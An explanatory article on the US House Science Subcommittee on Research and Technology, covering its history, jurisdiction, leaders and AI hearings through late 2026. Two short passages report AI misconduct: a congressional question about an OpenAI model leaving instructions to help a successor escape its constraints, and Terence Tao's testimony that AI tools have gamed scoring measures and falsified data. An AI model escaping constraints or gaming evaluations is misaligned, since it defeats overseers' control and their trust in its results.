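# The House Science Subcommittee on Research and Technology and its role in AI policy

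## What the subcommittee covers and how it came to oversee NIST and NSF

The Subcommittee on Research and Technology handles most federal science and technology policy in the US House of Representatives. It is one of five subcommittees of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the full committee). Two of the agencies it oversees matter most for artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, works on measurement and technical standards. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration called the AI Safety Institute. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds basic research and science education. Since 2024 it has also run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and students shared computing power, data and tools.

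As of December 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chairs the subcommittee, and Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, is its ranking member. Democrats won the House in November 2026, so they take control in January 2027.

Congress does most of its detailed work in committees. Each committee has a jurisdiction, meaning the subjects on which it may consider bills and question government agencies, and larger committees divide theirs among subcommittees. The majority party chairs every committee and subcommittee, and the senior member from the minority party is called the ranking member. A new bill goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. If the chair wants the bill to advance, the members hold a markup, a meeting at which they amend the text and vote on sending it to the House. A subcommittee can also hold a markup, but it reports only to the full committee.

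The full committee writes authorizations, which are laws that create or continue a program and may cap its spending. Other committees write the appropriations that provide the money, and they can provide less than the authorized amount. In 2007, Congress authorized more than $6 billion for NSF, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *A History of the Committee on Science and Technology* (2008), but NSF still needed an appropriation before it could spend the money.

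Each Congress lasts two years, and the 119th runs from January 2025 to January 2027. Committees adopt new rules at the start of each Congress, so there are several versions of the subcommittee's jurisdiction.

### From Sputnik to a standing committee

The full committee began as a response to the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite on 4 October 1957. On 5 March 1958 the House set up a temporary select committee of 13 members to study space exploration. It drafted the law that created NASA. Meanwhile, House leaders argued over what should replace the select committee. One proposal was a joint committee with the Senate, but Speaker Sam Rayburn opposed it and some House members feared that senators would overshadow them.

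On 21 July 1958 the House amended its rules to create a permanent Committee on Science and Astronautics with 25 members. The text of the resolution is in *Committee on Science and Astronautics*, part of Deschler's Precedents, the House's official compilation of its past practice. The resolution mostly concerned space, but it also gave the committee jurisdiction over the National Bureau of Standards (renamed NIST in 1988), NSF, science scholarships, and "scientific research and development."

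Neither agency had much to do with rockets. The committee gained oversight of them because the House was gathering civilian scientific agencies in one place, taking functions from the Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce and the Armed Services Committee. The chairs of both committees agreed to the transfer. The new committee's link to the two agencies that now matter for AI policy therefore dates from its first day and was something of a side effect.

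The permanent committee formally existed from July 1958 but started work in January 1959, so some accounts use the later date. After the July vote, according to Deschler's Precedents, the House elected no members to the new committee and referred no bills to it for the rest of that Congress. The select committee's members stayed on until the session ended.

For more than a decade after its creation, the committee mainly oversaw NASA. By the 1970s its reports also covered computer technology and genetic engineering, and Deschler's Precedents concluded that "as new technological advances take place, the committee's jurisdiction expands, accordingly." AI later came under the committee's jurisdiction in much the same way, without needing a vote.

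The House rewrote the list of subjects several times. In October 1974 it passed a reform, effective 3 January 1975, that renamed the body the Committee on Science and Technology and added civil aviation research, environmental research, non-nuclear energy research and the National Weather Service. Nuclear research followed in 1977. The 1974 reform also gave the committee oversight of all nonmilitary research and development across the government, including research at agencies whose laws other committees write.

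The next large change came in 1995, when Republicans took control of the House for the first time in 40 years. The committee gained marine research and the commercial application of energy technology, and kept NIST and NSF. Changes in how the committee worked probably mattered more to the subcommittees. The new majority limited most committees to four subcommittees, and the incoming chair moved hearings up to the full committee. The House Committee on Science and Technology counted an average of 174 hearings per Congress in the two Congresses before 1995, about 140 of them in subcommittees. Under the three Republican chairs who followed, the average was 85, and the full committee held more than 40 percent of those, leaving roughly 50 or fewer for the subcommittees.

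House Rule X assigns subjects to committees. The version in the House Science Committee's *First Annual Report of Activities* (2013) lists 14 items for that committee, including NIST, NSF, and scientific research, development and demonstration. It does not list artificial intelligence or computing of any kind.

### Two subcommittees become one

The first chair of the permanent committee refused to create lasting subcommittees. His successor set them up after taking over in 1961, and from 1963 one of them dealt with science, research and development. By 1973 that panel was handling NSF's authorization bills. Between 1967 and 1971 a separate small subcommittee dealt only with the Bureau of Standards.

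The names after that show two subjects that the committee joined, separated and joined again.

| Period | Research and NSF | Technology and NIST |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–1991 | Science, Research, and Technology | Same subcommittee |
| 1991–1993 | Science | Technology and Competitiveness |
| 1993–1995 | Science | Technology, Environment, and Aviation |
| 1995–2001 | Basic Research | Technology |
| 2001–2007 | Research | Environment, Technology, and Standards |
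| 2007–2013 | Research and Science Education | Technology and Innovation |
| January–June 2013 | Research | Technology |
| Since June 2013 | Research and Technology | Same subcommittee |

The single subcommittee of 1977–1991 seems to have covered both agencies. Sherwood Boehlert, who later chaired the full committee, worked there on education and fire prevention, and the Bureau of Standards, now NIST, was responsible for fire research. If the subcommittee did cover both, the 2013 merger restored an older arrangement.

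Computing fell on both sides of the split. NSF was paying to connect powerful computers into networks, an effort that a 1986 law promoted and that led toward the internet. The Computer Security Act of 1987 made the Bureau of Standards responsible for standards for all civilian government computers. In the late 1990s the Technology Subcommittee held the hearings on Y2K, the fear that older software would fail when the date changed to 2000.

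Separate subcommittees used to oversee NIST and NSF. In the 112th Congress (2011–2013), according to the House Science Committee's *Technology and Innovation* page, the Technology and Innovation Subcommittee covered NIST, technical standards, patents, technology transfer, voting technology and earthquake programs other than NSF's. According to the committee's *Jurisdiction* page as it stood in early 2013, the Research Subcommittee covered NSF (including its earthquake programs), university research, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and computing. Under that arrangement, an AI research program at NSF would have gone to the Research Subcommittee and an AI standard from NIST to the Technology and Innovation Subcommittee.

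The merger took place on 18 June 2013, five months into the 113th Congress. *Statement of Chairman Lamar Smith* (Smith, 2013) presented it as a way to save money by going from six subcommittees to five. Smith, who chaired the full committee, told members that its budget had fallen by more than 26 percent since 2010, and by about 12 percent in 2013 alone. He added that the merged subcommittee would "exercise the full combined jurisdiction" of the two old ones.

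*House Science Merges Two Subcommittees* (2013), a notice from the Association of State Drinking Water Administrators (ASDWA), reports that the vote was unanimous and that the new panel would have ten Republicans and eight Democrats. Smith's explanation is the only one on record here, and a chair has reasons to present a reorganization as a way to save money. Still, the unanimous vote suggests that Democrats saw no loss in the merger. Smith's case for it did not involve AI, but it gave the same members oversight of research funding, computing and technical standards some years before AI policy came to need all three.

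Because the subcommittee descends from two lines of predecessors, histories of it can be misleading. LegiStorm's *House Science, Space and Technology Committee Research and Technology Subcommittee*, an entry in a commercial directory of Congress, lists only Research and Science Education as the former name, omitting the line that brought oversight of NIST.

### The written jurisdiction, and where AI fits

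House Rule X sets the jurisdiction of the full committee. Rule VI of the committee's rules gives the subcommittee's long list of subjects, which range from nanotechnology and fire research to voting machines. The versions adopted in 2019 and 2025 are worth comparing, along with a different text on the committee's website.

On 6 February 2019, under a Democratic majority, the committee adopted rules that list the subjects the subcommittee covers (Congressional Record, 2019). The list includes neither AI nor quantum technology. The rules that a Republican-led committee adopted on 5 February 2025 keep the 2019 list and add three subjects: semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information science, and cybersecurity standards (Congressional Record, *Rules of the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology*, 2025). The 2025 list still doesn't include AI, although the committee adopted it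 more than two years after ChatGPT came out.

The website is another matter. There the House Science Committee describes the subcommittee as covering "Emerging technology policy, including biotechnology, artificial intelligence, and quantum."

| Subject | Rules of February 2019 | Rules of February 2025 | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | No | No | Yes |
| Quantum | No | Yes | Yes |
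| Semiconductors | No | Yes | No |
| Cybersecurity standards | No | Yes | No |
| Computing and information technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical standards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NIST, NSF and OSTP | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The website's text is undated. Its entry for the Energy Subcommittee includes the Energy Department's cybersecurity work, which is in the 2025 rules but not the 2019 rules, so the page is probably later than February 2019. By November 2024, LegiStorm had a description of the Research and Technology Subcommittee with the same opening as the website's, so that wording is older than the 2025 rules. It most likely came from the 2021 or 2023 rules. If so, the committee once had AI in its formal list, then went back to an older text in 2025 and added quantum and chips but not AI. This is an inference from wording, and staff could also have written the page without any vote.

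The House Science Committee's adopted rules determine the subcommittee's jurisdiction, and the committee's website is a poor guide to them. In December 2014, a year and a half after the merger, the website still listed separate jurisdictions for the Research and Technology subcommittees, although the menu on its *Hearings/Markups* page already listed the merged subcommittee.

The lack of an explicit mention of AI makes little practical difference. The 2025 list includes "computing, communications, networking, and information technology," and it is hard to think of an AI system outside those categories. The list also covers AI research by including NSF and all scientific research. It covers testing and evaluation by naming NIST, technical standards, and conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product meets a standard. Because the list includes OSTP, it covers White House AI policy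 to the extent that OSTP writes it. Mentioning AI explicitly would mostly help in a dispute with another subcommittee over jurisdiction.

The subcommittee's list includes tax, antitrust and regulatory policy as they relate to technological development and commercialization. This item grants much less power over AI companies than its wording suggests, because committee rules only divide up the jurisdiction the House has given the full committee, and Rule X doesn't give it authority over taxes, antitrust or the regulation of business. The committee worked with the Judiciary Committee on a 1984 law that eased antitrust obstacles to joint research. A bill to license AI developers or override state AI laws would likewise raise questions for other committees.

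### What the full committee's chair controls

Before listing the subcommittees, Rule VI keeps "such matters as determined by the Chair" under the full committee's jurisdiction. The 2019 version is worded slightly differently but appears to have the same effect.

The referral clause, paragraph (d), works the same way for individual bills. The chair of the full committee must promptly refer legislation to the appropriate subcommittee, "unless the Chair deems consideration is to be by the Committee." The clause sets no test or deadline for that decision and does not require a vote. A subcommittee chair who thinks a bill belongs with the subcommittee can only ask for it. An AI bill can therefore fall clearly within the subcommittee's subjects and never come before it.

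Under the 2025 rules in the Congressional Record, a subcommittee may hold legislative and oversight hearings on anything within its jurisdiction, but it may mark up only legislation that the full committee's chair has referred to it. Its permitted activities include "inquiries into the future." Subcommittee chairs need the full committee chair's agreement on dates, and subcommittees cannot meet at the same time as the full committee without permission. The full committee's chair assigns the majority's members to each subcommittee. The chair and the ranking member both sit on every subcommittee and can vote.

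When a subcommittee approves a bill, it is making a recommendation to the full committee, which normally waits 48 hours after receiving the subcommittee's report before considering the bill. Many bills get no markup at either level. In 2013, the year of the merger, the House Science Committee received 92 bills and resolutions and held five markups in full committee and three in subcommittees.

The subcommittee shares oversight of NIST, NSF and everything else on its subject list with the Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee. That subcommittee has no subject list of its own, and its authority extends to "all matters within the jurisdiction of the Committee." The rules do not rank one subcommittee above the other when both want to examine the same subject, such as how NIST tests AI models.

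Under Rule VIII, any investigation in the committee's name needs the approval of the full committee's chair. Subcommittees may still conduct general oversight "short of undertaking an investigation," though the rules don't define where oversight ends and an investigation begins. Under Rule IX, the full committee's chair also holds the power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. A subcommittee chair can write to an agency or an AI company to ask for an answer, but needs the full committee chair's signature to compel one.

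## Chairs and ranking members, and how they are chosen

The majority party in the House holds every chair, so control of the subcommittee changes when the majority does. Each party first picks its leader on the full committee, and the House confirms both choices by resolution early in the new Congress. The parties fill the subcommittee posts a few weeks later. Republicans leave most of the selection to their leader on the full committee, while Democrats on the committee bid for the posts in order of seniority and then vote. In 2025 the Republicans announced their subcommittee chairs on 30 January and the Democrats announced their ranking members on 5 February.

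The full committee's chair assigns the majority's members to each subcommittee and sets its party ratio. In the current Congress, the subcommittee has seven Republicans and five Democrats, and the full committee has 22 Republicans and 18 Democrats. Republicans therefore hold 58 percent of the seats on the subcommittee and 55 percent on the full committee.

Republicans also limit a member to three two-year terms as a committee's leader, including time as ranking member. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma reached the limit in January 2025, after four years as the full committee's ranking member and two as its chair. *119th Congress*, a profile of the committee by the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), gives the limit as the reason Brian Babin of Texas replaced him. Democrats have no equivalent rule, and Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas led their side of the committee for 12 years, from 2011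 to 2023.

A subcommittee chair presides over hearings, picks their subjects, invites most of the witnesses and writes to agencies and companies. Bills, subpoenas and investigations depend on the full committee's chair, so a subcommittee chair with strong views on AI can easily publicize them but needs that chair's support to act on them.

| Congress | Subcommittee chair | Subcommittee ranking member | Full committee chair | Full committee ranking member |
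|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113th (2013–2015) | Larry Bucshon (R) | Dan Lipinski (D) | Lamar Smith (R) | Eddie Bernice Johnson (D) |
| 114th (2015–2017) | Barbara Comstock (R) | Dan Lipinski (D) | Lamar Smith (R) | Eddie Bernice Johnson (D) |
| 115th (2017–2019) | Barbara Comstock (R) | Dan Lipinski (D) | Lamar Smith (R) | Eddie Bernice Johnson (D) |
| 116th (2019–2021) | Haley Stevens (D) | Jim Baird (R) | Eddie Bernice Johnson (D) | Frank Lucas (R) |
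| 117th (2021–2023) | Haley Stevens (D) | Mike Waltz (R) | Eddie Bernice Johnson (D) | Frank Lucas (R) |
| 118th (2023–2025) | Mike Collins (R) | Haley Stevens (D) | Frank Lucas (R) | Zoe Lofgren (D) |
| 119th (2025–2027) | Jay Obernolte (R) | Haley Stevens (D) | Brian Babin (R) | Zoe Lofgren (D) |

Some secondary lists of chairs in the 118th Congress have Obernolte and Collins swapped, with Obernolte at Research and Technology and Collins at Investigations and Oversight. According to COSSA, Obernolte replaced Collins at Research and Technology in 2025, so he can't already have been its chair.

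No chair of the subcommittee has served more than four years since the 2013 merger. Stevens has led its Democrats, as chair or ranking member, for eight years in a row, while the Republicans have had four leaders in that time.

### The three most recent subcommittee chairs

Haley Stevens became chair in 2019, in her first term in the House. *House Science Committee Debuts New Leadership* (Thomas, 2019) reported that the new Democratic majority gave all five subcommittee chairs to members new to the committee. Stevens represents suburbs of Detroit. Before running for Congress, she was chief of staff to the Obama administration's task force on rescuing the car industry, and she tends to approach AI through manufacturing.

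At a January 2026 hearing on the Trump administration's AI plan, she told the director of OSTP that she wanted to discuss carrying out the plan "while protecting American workers." According to Tech Policy Press's transcript, she argued that AI and competitiveness could not be separated from Michigan manufacturing, and that the future of manufacturing could not be separated from NIST. Her opening statement shows that she values NIST both for its work on AI and as part of her state's industrial base, though an opening statement is a weak guide to how a member will vote.

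Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican who owned a trucking company, chaired the subcommittee from 2023 to 2025. He too was in his first term when he took the post. His tenure began a few weeks after ChatGPT's release made AI a much larger subject in Congress. According to *Democrats score early win with Jon Ossoff over Mike Collins in Georgia* (Radcliffe, 2026), he argued for tax cuts, deregulation, stricter immigration enforcement and more domestic energy production in his 2026 run for the Senate. He did not campaign on AI policy, but his campaign released an AI-generated video that put invented words in the mouth of his opponent, Senator Jon Ossoff. The video drew criticism despite a disclaimer that it was AI-generated.

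Jay Obernolte has a much closer connection to the subject. He studied engineering at the California Institute of Technology and earned a master's degree in artificial intelligence from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1997. By then he had founded FarSight Studios, a video game developer that he still owns. He was mayor of Big Bear Lake and then spent six years in the California State Assembly before entering Congress in January 2021. He earned a doctorate in public administration in 2020, with a dissertation on budget conflicts between the executive and the legislature.

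Obernolte was the top Republican on the Investigations and Oversight Subcommittee for four years before moving to Research and Technology. In 2024 he and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, co-chaired a bipartisan House task force on AI. The task force covered AI questions that belong to many committees, so Obernolte became a leading House Republican on AI before he chaired this subcommittee. In April 2026 House Republicans elected him chair of their Policy Committee, a party leadership post. Because he has held these other posts, it is hard to tell how much of his influence on AI policy comes from the subcommittee.

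He supports a larger federal role in evaluating AI and opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, which he wants a national standard to override. Roll Call (2026) reported that his 2026 bill to establish CAISI in law would authorize $20 million a year for the center, compared with the up to $10 million Congress had provided for fiscal 2026. He seems to have wanted considerably more. The House Science Committee Republicans list two amendments that he offered to his own bill and then withdrew. One would have raised the authorization to $100 million, and the other would have let the center hire as many technical experts as its work required. Because he withdrew both, it is unclear how many colleagues would have supported them.

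### What the full committee's leaders wanted

Johnson and Lucas worked on AI together before it became a prominent subject. In 2020 Johnson introduced the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, with Lucas as a cosponsor, and it became law the following January. She wanted coordinated federal AI research and AI that people could trust, and the law required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI's risks. Lucas shared the interest in research and standards. After becoming chair in 2023, he emphasized competition with China more, warning that America's rivals were catching up.

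Babin, a dentist by profession, led the Space and Aeronautics Subcommittee before he took over the full committee. In his first statement as chair, which COSSA quotes, he discussed science and technology as a whole. He called China a growing threat, said that falling behind was "not an option," and complained of red tape and the "sluggish pace of bureaucracy." The red tape he meant was mostly in spaceflight, so it is largely unclear from the statement which AI rules he would oppose. He wants light regulation of industry, but he also supports more funding for CAISI, the federal center for AI. When the committee took up Obernolte's bill in June 2026, he said he supported authorizing more than $20 million a year for the center, Roll Call reported.

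Zoe Lofgren, whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, has been the full committee's ranking member since 2023. She has been more willing than Babin to call for regulation, though she usually pairs such calls with support for the industry. In a statement about AI in farming, published by Capitol Releases, she cited "great possibilities but also valid concerns" and the need to protect and develop the workforce. Her committee post also makes her a co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI and the economy.

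The two parties' leaders on the committee have still found a good deal to agree on. After the full committee approved ten AI bills in June 2026, Lofgren thanked colleagues from both parties and said the bills addressed the "nuance and complexity" of the issues, according to her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026). Her office's *Lofgren and Obernolte Lead Introduction of American Leadership in Fusion Act* (2026) announced a fusion energy bill that she and Obernolte introduced together in September. Both are Californians interested in technology, and they will probably keep working together after they trade places in the majority and minority.

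### The 2026 elections and the handover

All three of the subcommittee's most recent chairs had difficult elections in 2026, and only Obernolte will be in the next Congress. Stevens gave up her House seat to run for the Senate in Michigan but lost the Democratic primary in August. Collins won the Republican nomination for the Senate in Georgia with Donald Trump's endorsement, but CBS News (2026) projected that he lost to Ossoff on 3 November.

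Obernolte came close to losing. His was the last congressional race in California to be settled, and the Associated Press called it on 16 November, almost two weeks after the vote. Miller (2026), in *5 races that changed the face of California's congressional delegation*, described the race as unexpectedly close and attributed the Republicans' losses in the state largely to Proposition 50, Democratic Governor Gavin Newsom's redistricting plan. Republicans kept only four of California's 52 seats, including those of Obernolte and Vince Fong, another member of the subcommittee. Darrell Issa, also a California Republican on the subcommittee, is not among the four. Babin's district in southeast Texas is far safer for a Republican, at about 18 points more Republican than the country as a whole.

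Under the Republican term limit, Babin could serve as ranking member of the full committee until January 2031 if he remains in the House and his party chooses him. Obernolte has spent only one term as the subcommittee's top Republican, so he could stay on as its ranking member.

Lofgren announced on 4 November that she would seek the chair of the full committee, and FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) treats her as its expected leader. She has chaired other House committees but never this one. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026), she says that "first and foremost" she will work to stop what she calls the Trump administration's politicization of science, and then promises to restore support for scientific institutions. She turns to AI after that, alongside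 quantum technology and fusion, with a call to "build responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation."

Lofgren's goal of regulating AI may be the hardest part of her agenda to carry out, since binding rules for companies would probably need the involvement of other committees. She also expects politics to make AI legislation harder than bills on quantum technology or fusion, FedScoop reported, although she noted that all three have had bipartisan support in the past.

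Oversight of science funding is likely to take up much of the committee's time in 2027. Before the election, Lofgren said that the administration had "taken a sledgehammer to the foundation of science research and innovation" (Daniel, 2026, *Democrats Outline Priorities for Next Congress’ House Science Committee*). Her oversight targets include money that the administration appears to be withholding from NSF, and political appointees' role in deciding who gets research grants. The subcommittee has jurisdiction over NSF, so its next chair may spend more time on grants than on AI.

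The funding dispute could also change how the committee writes AI bills. Lofgren told FedScoop that she wants laws to be "more prescriptive on how money is spent," and Deborah Ross, the top Democrat on the Energy Subcommittee, wants to leave agencies much less discretion. For a program such as NAIRR, a bill could specify what NSF must provide and to whom, details that earlier bills might have left to the agency.

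Lofgren is already preparing for investigations. On 12 November she told agencies, companies and individuals connected with the committee's oversight to preserve their records, as the title of House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026) indicates. If she becomes chair and the committee keeps its current rules, she will be able to subpoena them.

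The subcommittee's next chair is not yet known. Stevens would have been the obvious choice. The other four Democrats on the subcommittee, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, Luz Rivas of California, Sarah McBride of Delaware and April McClain Delaney of Maryland, all entered the House in January 2025. Their short tenure may not count against them, because the last time Democrats took over the committee they gave every subcommittee to a newcomer. The chair could equally go to someone not now on the subcommittee, including a newly elected member of Congress. The committee held its first business meeting of 2019 on 6 February, and a similar timetable in 2027 would put the decision in late January or early February.

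## Hearings and oversight letters on AI

Holding a hearing is one of the easiest things the subcommittee can do about AI, since its chair doesn't need a bill to hold one. Letters are easier still because any member can send one, but neither hearings nor letters can force an agency to change what it does.

### How a hearing works

The chair picks the subject and most of the witnesses, but House rules let the minority call its own witnesses for at least one day of a hearing if a majority of minority members ask. The parties seldom need this procedure because the majority normally lets the minority choose one of the three or four witnesses. When the only witness is an administration official, as in January 2026, the minority has to make its case through questions.

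Before a hearing, staff write a charter, a short background paper that explains the hearing's purpose and introduces the witnesses. Witnesses submit written testimony, then summarize it aloud in about five minutes. Members question them for five minutes each, alternating between the parties. The official record of a June 2023 AI hearing (House Science Committee, 2023) starts with the charter and includes the leaders' statements in both spoken and written form.

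A member's opening statement can differ in tone from what she tells a witness in person. In *Ranking Member Stevens' Opening Statement at Hearing on AI Action Plan*, Stevens (2026) accused the Trump administration of "actively undermining" NIST and called the uncertainty facing chip manufacturers "appalling." *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2026) shows that Stevens told the witness she didn't want to see NIST undermined and that the uncertainty was "really frustrating."

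An official who testifies can decline to answer or say that another department is responsible. The committee gets a public answer it can quote later, and sometimes an idea for a bill. Making someone testify takes a subpoena, which the minority can't issue. In August 2026, House Democrats wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath. According to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026), only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen. The Democrats instead sent OpenAI written questions, including one about whether an OpenAI model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints.

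### Who holds the AI hearings

AI hearings can take place in the full committee or a subcommittee, with no fixed rule for which. These are some of the main hearings since 2018.

| Date | Held by | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Two subcommittees jointly | Artificial intelligence |
| June 2019 | Full committee | Social and ethical implications of AI |
| September 2022 | Research and Technology | Trustworthy AI |
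| 22 June 2023 | Full committee | AI and the national interest |
| October 2023 | Two subcommittees jointly | Managing AI's risks |
| 6 February 2024 | Research and Technology, with Energy | AI in scientific discovery |
| 8 April 2025 | Research and Technology | DeepSeek |
| 14 January 2026 | Research and Technology | The Trump administration's AI Action Plan |
| 21 April 2026 | Research and Technology | Robotics |
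| 1 December 2026 | Research and Technology | AI's benefits |

The full committee has tended to address the broadest questions. At its June 2023 hearing, about seven months after ChatGPT's release, Lucas asked how the committee could strengthen American leadership in AI and make the technology safe. He wanted safeguards "without overregulation" and said the United States should not copy China's approach, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Opening Statement for Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, Lofgren (2023) was enthusiastic about AI's benefits but warned of misinformation, discrimination and threats to cybersecurity.

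Joint hearings make sense when a subject falls under two subcommittees. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Opening Statement for Hearing on the Promise of AI*, Lofgren (2024) described the February 2024 hearing as being about AI's promise for scientific innovation. NSF funds much of the relevant research, but the Energy Department owns much of the computing power. Babin noted in 2026 that the department's national laboratories have three of the world's fastest supercomputers.

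The Research and Technology Subcommittee has handled the narrower subjects on its own. In April 2025 it held a hearing on DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose V3 and R1 models had alarmed many people in Washington. Lofgren (2025) told the subcommittee that the threat to American leadership was now "plain as day." That fall CAISI published an assessment of DeepSeek's national security implications, which Obernolte later praised. It is unclear whether the hearing influenced the assessment.

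Stevens talked about Michigan again at the robotics hearing a year later. In *Ranking Member Stevens' Opening Statement at Hearing on Robotics* (Stevens, 2026), she recalled that General Motors had industrial robots in its plants by 1961. She credited the United Auto Workers with negotiating policies on robots that protected workers and raised wages.

The full committee's leaders also take part in subcommittee hearings, so the work is less strictly divided than it appears in the table. In January 2026, Babin and Lofgren both gave opening statements and asked their questions ahead of most of the subcommittee's own members.

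### Michael Kratsios and the AI Action Plan

Obernolte chaired the January hearing before the Research and Technology Subcommittee. The only witness was OSTP director Michael Kratsios, who helped write the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Members pressed him mainly on state AI laws, the future of CAISI, cuts at NIST and the government's use of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

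The argument over state laws concerned an executive order President Trump had signed the month before. Lofgren said the order directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from them. She thought the order was unconstitutional. She conceded that some California bills had gone too far, but objected to blocking state laws while Congress passed none of its own.

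Obernolte responded during his own questions, arguing that states should keep a role in regulating AI but that Congress should first define which matters are federal. Kratsios agreed that Congress had to act and said 50 different sets of rules would favor large technology companies, which can afford to comply with them all. He added that, under the order, the administration's proposed legislation would not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data infrastructure and states' own use of AI. This leaves many questions open, including whether a state could require safety tests for the most capable models.

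Obernolte asked whether Congress should establish CAISI in law. He thought it unhealthy for each administration to create a new body for the same long-term work. Kratsios called the center "very important" and said it should concentrate on standards, which NIST is good at. He did not say whether Congress should establish it in law.

Kratsios's later answer to Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, suggests that he and Obernolte also differ on what the center is for. McBride asked about her bill with Obernolte to standardize the documents that describe how an AI model performs. Kratsios complained of an "unfortunate overemphasis" on evaluating a few frontier models, the most capable ones. He expected most businesses to use smaller models adapted to particular jobs, and wanted NIST to develop ways for a bank or a hospital to test its own. Obernolte had praised evaluating frontier models as critical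 work. NIST can in principle do both, but the center has a small budget and may have to choose between them.

Stevens, who once worked at NIST, focused on its funding. She said the administration's 2026 budget would cut the agency by $325 million and eliminate 500 laboratory jobs. She also asked Kratsios to commit to giving NIST's Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which helps small manufacturers adopt new technology, a central role in a forthcoming national strategy. He replied that the Commerce Department ran the program and that he would talk to its secretary, Howard Lutnick.

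Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and former OSTP employee, got a similar answer about staff. He said that NIST had fired more than 400 people and that NSF had lost over a third of its workforce, while the administration was trying to recruit technologists for a new program, Tech Force. Kratsios considered these separate issues. He said that more than 35,000 people had expressed interest in Tech Force, but that he was "not familiar with the particular firings at NIST."

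His defense has some merit, since OSTP coordinates science policy and doesn't run NIST. But it left the Democrats without a commitment from anyone who runs the agency. Congress later rejected most of the administration's proposed cuts to science agencies through appropriations, as FedScoop reported.

The sharpest exchange was about Grok. Users had recently got the chatbot to generate thousands of sexual images of people without their consent, including images of children. Lofgren asked whether federal agencies were still using Grok under a deal from September 2025, and whether Kratsios had discussed the matter with the president or the Justice Department. Kratsios said he was not involved in procurement. He thought agencies should remove employees who misused AI tools, but he opposed "blanket restrictions" on the technology. Lofgren said she would send a letter opening an investigation, and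 invited Republicans to sign it. She had shown the letter to Babin the day before.

When the full committee took up ten AI bills in June, Babin said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the hearing had explored what Congress could do to build on the action plan. The hearing can't have inspired all ten bills, because Obernolte, McBride and Vince Fong had each promoted an existing bill of their own in January, and all three are on the list in Lofgren (2026), *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*. The hearing did more to publicize those three bills than to supply ideas for them.

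### Terence Tao's warning

The subcommittee returned to AI on 1 December 2026 with a hearing called "Innovation at Work: How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery." Democrats described the subject more neutrally. The title of Lofgren's statement, as Targeted News Service published it, refers to AI's impact on "the scientific enterprise."

The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) lists four witnesses: Gevorg Grigoryan, co-founder and chief technology officer of the drug-design company Generate:Biomedicines; Donald Overton Jr., who leads A11yVets; Olivia Gámez Holzhaus, who founded and runs Rhodium Scientific; and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles.

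Tao (2026), in *Testimony of Dr. Terence Tao*, began with the benefits of AI for mathematics. AI agents have solved many long-standing open problems, often with little expertise from the people running them. Mathematicians used to study one problem at a time, but teams of people and AI tools can now survey thousands of questions at once. Calculations or proofreading that took weeks can take hours. Tao called this change a new industrial revolution for his field.

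Tao warned that AI can produce answers faster than people can understand them. In the past, mathematicians usually had to understand a hard problem deeply before they could solve it. Now, he testified, "the answers flood in first," and people are slower to work out where they came from, how they relate to the rest of mathematics and what to study next. Someone can generate an enormous proof that no expert can explain. Students who give their assignments to AI get the answers without developing the intuition the work was supposed to teach.

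Tao compared this to the Green Revolution in farming, which relieved famine but brought unhealthy diets and unsustainable agriculture. He expects mathematics to adapt, but until it does, he considers the field a cautionary tale about Silicon Valley's "rapid and careless deployment" of AI.

The second half of Tao's argument went beyond mathematics. AI does best when someone can quickly and reliably check the result, and few kinds of work are easier to check than a mathematical proof. With messy real-world data or a subjective goal, an AI system may take a shortcut that nobody notices. Tao said that AI tools had gamed the measures used to score them, pushed mathematical models beyond their safe range and even falsified data. Human scientists do such things too, but he doubted that safeguards designed for people would catch a highly capable model. If he is right, the speed of recent progress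 in mathematics is a poor guide to how far a hospital or government agency can trust the same systems. But his three-page testimony doesn't describe any specific cases, and this part of it is outside his field.

He wanted the United States to train many more people who can "explain, audit, and control AI systems." He also called for strenuous testing and regulation of new models, and for more federal research funding. NSF and NIST could do much of the training, research and testing.

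Tao's last proposal was that Congress revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave lawmakers expert advice on technology until Congress closed it in 1995. A revived office would give members advice on AI that was independent of both the companies and the administration.

### The 2023 letter about AI safety grants

The committee's best-known letter on AI was bipartisan. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 had given NIST a long list of AI tasks, and NIST was setting up the AI Safety Institute, with plans to pay outside organizations for AI safety research.

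On 14 December, the chairs and ranking members of the full committee and two of its subcommittees wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). Lucas and Lofgren signed for the full committee, Collins and Stevens for Research and Technology, and Obernolte and Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, for Investigations and Oversight.

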